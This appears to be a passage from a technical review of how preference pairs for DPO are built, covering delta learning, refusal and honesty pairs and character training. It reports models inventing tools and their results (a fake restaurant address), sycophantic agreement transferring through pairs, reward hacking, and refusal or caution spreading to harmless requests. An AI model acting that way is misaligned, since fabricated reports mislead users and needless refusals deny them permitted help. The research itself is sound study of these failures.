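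If DPO learns mainly from the difference between two responses, the preferred one doesn't have to be better than what the target model already writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) first tests this by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, as the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When the preference labels were reversed, the average fell to 1.1. When both responses in each pair had three headings, it was almost unchanged at 6.1.

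The model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond either example. The same could happen with an accidental difference. If the preferred responses are always one sentence longer, the model may learn to add much more than one sentence.

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on general ability. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI that had not yet had preference training. They used the prompts from its original preference dataset, but paired a small model's response, as the preferred one, with a response from an even smaller model of the same family. The original Tülu 3 pairs used responses from much larger models, and GPT-4o judged them at a cost of about $10,000.

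| Preference pairs | Average of 11 benchmarks after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 57.5 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 | several stronger models |

The Qwen pairs matched the original dataset, but Qwen 2.5 3B outscored the target model on the MATH benchmark, 63.1 to 31.2. The Llama pairs are better evidence because Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below the target's 76.0, and training on its preferred responses still raised the target to 81.5.

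Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference in quality has to be by making 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's average score rose with the difference in rating until that difference reached about 0.55 points, and larger differences brought no further gain.

Two kinds of pairs did not fit the pattern. Pairs with preferred responses from the 1.5B model helped less than the difference in rating would predict, probably because that model is much weaker than the target. Pairs that preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made the target worse. Both responses became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when even the dispreferred response is much better than what the target writes.

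They also explain with a simple classifier why weak teachers can help. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate when its direction is closer to the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the true direction and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers, which helps if

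$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 n > 0.$$

The term $n$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. If $\alpha_0$ is 0.8 and the teachers' values are 0.5 and 0.3, the first part is 0.072, so training helps as long as $n$ is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so $n$ is close to zero. But language models trained on similar text may share errors, which would weaken this argument.

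### When the same model always writes the preferred response

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* questions whether these gains carry over to other models, because two fixed generators also differ in style. If the larger model uses a feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with an accuracy of

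$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, guessing which model wrote a response from its bullet points alone is right 75% of the time. Using many generators can reduce this accuracy, because a given habit then appears in both preferred and dispreferred responses.

The experiments started from a preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, with responses from many models and labels from a language model. Training on it raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 38.75% to 43.55%. Training on responses from only one larger and one smaller model changed the score by an average of −0.14 points across several such pairs. Six other target models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from a Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B pair than from the original data, and half of them got worse. Adding more generators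 without a judge recovered part of the loss for most models.

This conflicts with the results from Geng and colleagues, who raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average score from 50.0 to 55.0 by training it to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, slightly more than the original OLMo 2 pairs achieved. Neither target size nor the use of generators from one family can fully explain the conflict, because the later experiments also included 7B and 8B targets and pairs of models from the same family. The generators, prompts and benchmarks differed too. Until someone runs both recipes on the same target, developers can't assume that a particular pair of generators will work.

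The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning to train Olmo 3, its family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers first tried to update the OLMo 2 preference data by using better models to write the responses. This brought no improvement, probably because the responses were all so good that the pairs had little contrast. The developers then built GPT-judged pairs with a deliberate difference in quality, which did much better than the OLMo 2 data. Delta-learning pairs and judged pairs improved different abilities, and combining them gave the best overall results.

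Neither type of pair was matched for length. Before filtering, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs.

The pairs can also pass on habits that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The experiments include Olmo 3's preference data and pairs with Qwen3-32B responses as preferred and Qwen3-0.6B responses as dispreferred.

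### How good does the preferred response have to be?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a different conclusion from Geng and colleagues, although they started from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They collected five responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. By choosing which responses to pair, they could vary the quality of the preferred response while keeping the reward margin about the same, or vary the margin while keeping the preferred response fixed. The win rates are length-controlled and come from AlpacaEval 2.

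| What changes | Average score of the preferred response | Reward margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better preferred response, wide margin | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better preferred response, narrow margin | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Wider margin, same preferred response | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Wider margin, same preferred response | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

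A better preferred response added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider margin between the two responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. The source of the dispreferred response can matter more than its quality. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of pairs whose dispreferred responses were on-policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good preferred responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones.

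They found that the margin had a small effect, which is compatible with the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. Even the narrowest margin here may already be large enough to learn from, although the two groups used different rating scales. TPR's curriculum fits this too, since it worked slightly better after its false claims became less blatant.

Studies disagree about whether improving the preferred response beyond the target model's own level helps. Geng and colleagues found that doing so added little to their average score across 11 benchmarks. On UltraFeedback prompts, Pan and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 30.9% to 36.5% by replacing the second-best response with the best one, but scores on their other four benchmarks rose by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. Much of the conflict therefore comes from AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers and style can count for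 more than on tests of knowledge or mathematics.

Pan and colleagues also argue from theory that the preferred responses limit what DPO can achieve. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses, and each pair combines independent draws from the two, the model with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

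When $\beta = 1$ and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, the formula gives exactly $\pi_w$, so the trained model can only match the preferred responses. But at the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a type of response that is 1.2 times as common among preferred responses as among dispreferred ones gets a factor of about 6.2. The formula therefore allows the kind of overshoot that Geng and colleagues saw with bold headings. It doesn't directly apply to revised pairs, because a revision isn't drawn independently of the original.

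The AlpacaEval results are also evidence against a strict limit. Qwen 2.5 3B had a win rate of 17.8%, but the target model reached 36.1% after training on pairs in which Qwen's responses were preferred. That is close to the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues achieved with the best of five responses, although Geng and colleagues had several times as many prompts.

Good preferred responses don't guarantee a good result either. Pan and colleagues show that DPO approximates ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses if $\beta$ is small and the target model keeps writing new dispreferred responses during training. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, this kind of DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning. In the dataset with fresh GPT-4-turbo answers, Llama also wrote the dispreferred responses, but only once, before training began. Fine-tuning on that dataset raised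 the MixEval-Hard score by up to 2.45 points, while DPO lowered it by at least 5.00, even after a single pass through the data. A developer who has excellent answers from a stronger model, but no close revisions, may do better to fine-tune on those answers than to pair them with old samples from the target model.

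## How are pairs built for refusals, honesty and character?

When instructed to, most chat models can already refuse a dangerous request or admit that they don't know something. Training has to make them do so without the instruction, and only when appropriate. A developer can therefore have the target model write the preferred response with such an instruction, then leave the instruction out of the training data. Alternatively, a person or a stronger model can write the response.

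### Refusals in the model's own words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two sources of preferred responses for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the video platform Bilibili. The dispreferred response was the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer to an unsafe request. The preferred response was either a refusal from a collection written by people or the model's own refusal, generated when instructed to refuse in a system prompt (text placed before the conversation).

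They adopted the self-written refusals. According to Li and colleagues, training on the human-written ones made the model refuse too often and forget other things it had learned. They attribute this to the high perplexity of the human-written text. For a response of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

so a perplexity of 10 means that the model gives each token a probability of one in ten, on (geometric) average. A 30-token refusal then has a log-probability of −69, compared with −33 at a perplexity of 3.

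Such text can cause too many refusals, even though DPO has trouble making very unlikely responses likely. The model only has to learn an opening such as "I am sorry", after which it can finish the refusal in its own words.

Their printed example, a request for help creating a computer virus, suggests another explanation. The human-written refusal apologises, says that it can't answer for now, and invites another question, so it would fit any request. The self-written one declines to give steps for making a virus, explains the damage viruses do, and recommends antivirus software. Training can lower the loss on the first refusal by making the same sentence more likely after every prompt, which works less well for a refusal that depends on the request. If this is the reason, people could get the same benefit by writing more specific refusals. Li and colleagues report useful experience, but they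 give no refusal rates for either version.

### When another model writes the safe answer

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how the choice of who writes the responses affects safety. They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and trained each with DPO on several sets of pairs. All the sets used the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Each trained model then answered 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5.

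| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Average attack success rate | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people in SafeRLHF | target model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |
| Written by GPT-4o | target model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Written by a larger open model | target model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| Best from six similar models | worst from the same six | 28.3% | 3–45% |
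| Best from eleven models | worst from the same eleven | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| Original SafeRLHF pairs | original SafeRLHF pairs | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Best of the target model's own | worst of the target model's own | 14.3% | 1–29% |

Pairs written entirely by the target model gave the lowest rate for all six models, and the three sets that paired its responses with another author's gave the highest. But these sets also differed in how responses were selected. A reward model chose both responses in the self-written pairs, whereas a fixed rule labelled the pairs that included GPT-4o responses. The two mixed pools also used the reward model, so they are a fairer comparison. Against them, the advantage of self-written pairs is 8 to 14 points instead of about 40.

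The results don't include the six models before DPO, so they rank the recipes but can't show whether the worst ones made a model less safe. Without that baseline, it's also hard to compare the results with the experiment in which refusal training reduced refusals, where both responses came from the target model too.

The ranking changes under a cruder test that counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, pairs from the pool of eleven models did best or tied for best on all six targets, with an average attack success rate of 36% against 54% for self-written pairs. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, because a model trained on its own text may refuse in words that the list of phrases misses, as one did when it replied that the instruction was "not appropriate for this platform".

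To find out why the borrowed responses did badly, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell preferred from dispreferred responses. The classifier's scores for the two sides hardly overlapped when GPT-4o had written the preferred responses, but overlapped much more for self-written pairs. The DPO loss also fell almost to zero within the first few steps on the GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly on the self-written ones.

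The loss was near zero but the attack success rate was still high, so whatever the models had learned separated the training pairs almost perfectly without stopping them from answering harmful requests. This is stronger evidence that they learned a superficial cue than easy separation alone, which could also happen because refusals are easy to tell from harmful answers.

Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the cue. The attack success rate was 51% with pairs that set human-preferred responses against a model's own, and they tried three corrections to these pairs. The rate was 49% after matching average length, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of the corrections clearly helped. General style controls may not be enough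 when the two responses come from different sources.

Across all the datasets, attack success rates were lowest when the pairs were moderately separable. Pairs that were very hard to tell apart gave worse results, perhaps because the safety difference between their responses was too weak or inconsistent to learn from.

The choice of author made little difference to general ability. When Wang and colleagues applied the same recipes to UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five benchmarks varied by at most 2 points. But these benchmarks don't measure whether a safety-trained model also refuses harmless requests. Attack success rate doesn't measure this either, since a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero.

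### Why refusal pairs need counterparts

If every prompt in a dataset is harmful and every preferred response is a refusal, the labels fit the rule "refuse harmful requests", but they fit the rule "refuse" just as well. The feature calculation that separated correctness from formality also works here. Let the first feature be 1 if a response refuses at all, and let the second be 1 only if it refuses a harmful request. A pair that prefers refusing a harmful request to answering it has

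$$\Delta\phi = (1,1) - (0,0) = (1,1),$$

so the step raises both weights equally, and refusals of harmless requests become more likely too.

A counterpart pair has a harmless prompt, with a helpful answer as the preferred response and a refusal as the dispreferred one. Its difference is $(0,0) - (1,0) = (-1,0)$. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average difference is $(0, 0.5)$, which neither encourages nor discourages refusal in general but still favours refusing harmful requests.

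If a share $q$ of the pairs are counterparts, the first training step changes the score of refusing a harmless request by an amount proportional to $1 - 2q$, and that of refusing a harmful one by $2 - 3q$. Without counterparts, these values are 1 and 2. When $q$ is one third, they are 0.33 and 1. When it is two thirds, they are −0.33 and 0, so the step no longer raises the score of refusing harmful requests. A real network may already distinguish harmful from harmless requests much better than this calculation assumes, and later steps give more weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. The best proportion therefore has to be found by testing on both kinds of request.

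The harmless prompts should also resemble the harmful ones. If the harmful prompts are about computer viruses and the harmless ones are about pizza dough, the model can learn to refuse whenever it sees the word "virus". Including a harmless question about how antivirus software detects a virus prevents this. For harmless prompts, the refusal is the dispreferred response, so stock phrases such as "I cannot" no longer predict which response is preferred.

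### Admitting that a tool is missing

Honesty pairs need the same balance, because a model could avoid inventing anything by always claiming it can't help. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of pair for models that call external tools, such as a restaurant database. When the necessary tool is missing, the preferred response admits it, and the dispreferred one invents the tool and its output. When the tool is available, the preferred response calls it correctly, and the dispreferred one refuses.

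Their test has 296 requests for each of two situations, one where the model has no tools and one where it has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges whether the answer invents or misuses a tool. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no tools and was asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, it claimed to have looked it up and gave "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

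Yin and colleagues tried to correct ReCall-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it calls tools. The last column in the table is its average reward on tasks it can solve with the tools provided.

| Model | Invention with no tool | Invention with an irrelevant tool | Reward when tools are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
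| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |
| ReCall-7B told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

DPO reduced invention far more than an explicit instruction did. It reversed about 62% of the increase that reinforcement learning had caused, but also 48% of the gain in usefulness. Yin and colleagues see this as a basic trade-off between reliability and capability.

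The table doesn't show that the honesty pairs improved this trade-off. Invention rises with reward through all five rows, so DPO may only have moved ReCall-7B part of the way back towards the model it came from. The right comparison would be with an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint whose reward was also 0.34. If that checkpoint invented tools more than 55.8% of the time, the pairs would have reduced invention more than stopping the training early would have.

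It is also unclear how much the counterparts helped, because Yin and colleagues report no run without them. The counterparts may have been too easy, since their dispreferred response refuses outright, whereas the tasks that determine the reward require the model to combine several tool calls. A model can learn not to refuse and still get worse at choosing the right sequence of calls.

### Who writes a character?

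Developers also use preference pairs to give a model a consistent character, which affects how the model responds more than what it says. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. Each character has a constitution, a list of about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".

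A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the preferred responses. Its system prompt contains the constitution and tells it not to mention its traits. The target model writes the dispreferred responses to the same prompts without any such instructions, so the responses in each pair differ in author as well as in character. The DPO loss adds a fine-tuning term for the preferred response and a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

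In a second stage, the model writes 12,000 texts in its new character, such as letters to its former self and conversations between two copies of itself, and is then fine-tuned on them.

Maiya and colleagues offered a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to choose one to adopt in its response without naming it. GLM 4.5 Air then judged which trait the response showed. They used this method instead of asking the models to describe themselves, because such self-reports are unreliable. From 25,000 such choices for each model and character, they ranked about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character. The rise could come from the shared constitution or from the shared teacher, since GLM had written the preferred responses for all three models.

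Another test is less open to this objection. A classifier had to identify which of the eleven characters had produced a response. GLM wrote the preferred responses for every character, so habits it shows in all of them can't help the classifier. The test conversation began with a reply from the original model, which tends to make the trained model revert to its old manner. The classifier's F1 score was between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages.

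The second stage, which used self-written text, therefore made the character more stable. But it also added new data and more training, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of self-written text. Maiya and colleagues did not compare GLM's preferred responses with those the target model wrote under the same constitution, which would be the equivalent for character of the comparison made for refusals.

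They report little or no loss of general ability except for the malicious character, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. This mostly holds on the five benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the one devoted to human flourishing. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

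A model can also learn from its own prompted behaviour without any pairs. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, had each target model answer prompts normally, while a frozen copy with a constitution $c$ in its system prompt supplied probabilities for the same tokens. Training lowers

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c, x)\big],$$

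so the model learns to answer as if the constitution were always present. Both the text and the judgement come from the same original model, which removes the difference in authorship.

The intended character is risk-averse but not timid. It should take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100, but prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5. Dhoot and colleagues compared this self-teaching method with three others, including DPO on 600 pairs of answers to multiple-choice gambles. On new formats, the best self-taught versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the other methods. On two Gemma models, the other methods did as well or better. The comparison favours self-teaching somewhat, because it uses the best of twelve constitutions.

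When Dhoot and colleagues removed the fixed options and asked for a free allocation of money, the DPO models often answered in the format of their training data and staked the whole budget on the gamble. The self-taught Gemma-4-31B was too cautious on every question close to the point where a gamble becomes worthwhile, so caution, like refusal, can spread to cases where it isn't wanted.

Training a character can also have mixed effects on safety. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not preference pairs, to train three characters into OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Some forms of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) became less common, but two of the three resulting models did somewhat worse than the original on a test of harmful actions by AI agents.

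### What remains untested on frontier models

None of these studies trained a current frontier model. The experiments on refusals and honesty, and the main ones on character, used models with at most 8 billion parameters, while Dhoot and colleagues used models with up to 31 billion. Frontier developers often have no stronger model to supply responses, so in practice they choose between self-written responses and ones from people or older models, a choice these studies don't test at frontier scale.

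The honesty results may not carry over either. When Yin and colleagues tested Kimi K2, a 2025 model with about a trillion parameters, without giving it any tools, it invented one in only 1.0% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 4.4%. With so few errors to correct, DPO might reduce usefulness less, or the pairs might mostly teach needless refusals. Model size alone is a poor guide to which is more likely. All four models tested by Dhoot and colleagues followed the constitution when it was in the prompt, but the two Gemma models learned it much more fully through training than the two Qwen models did.
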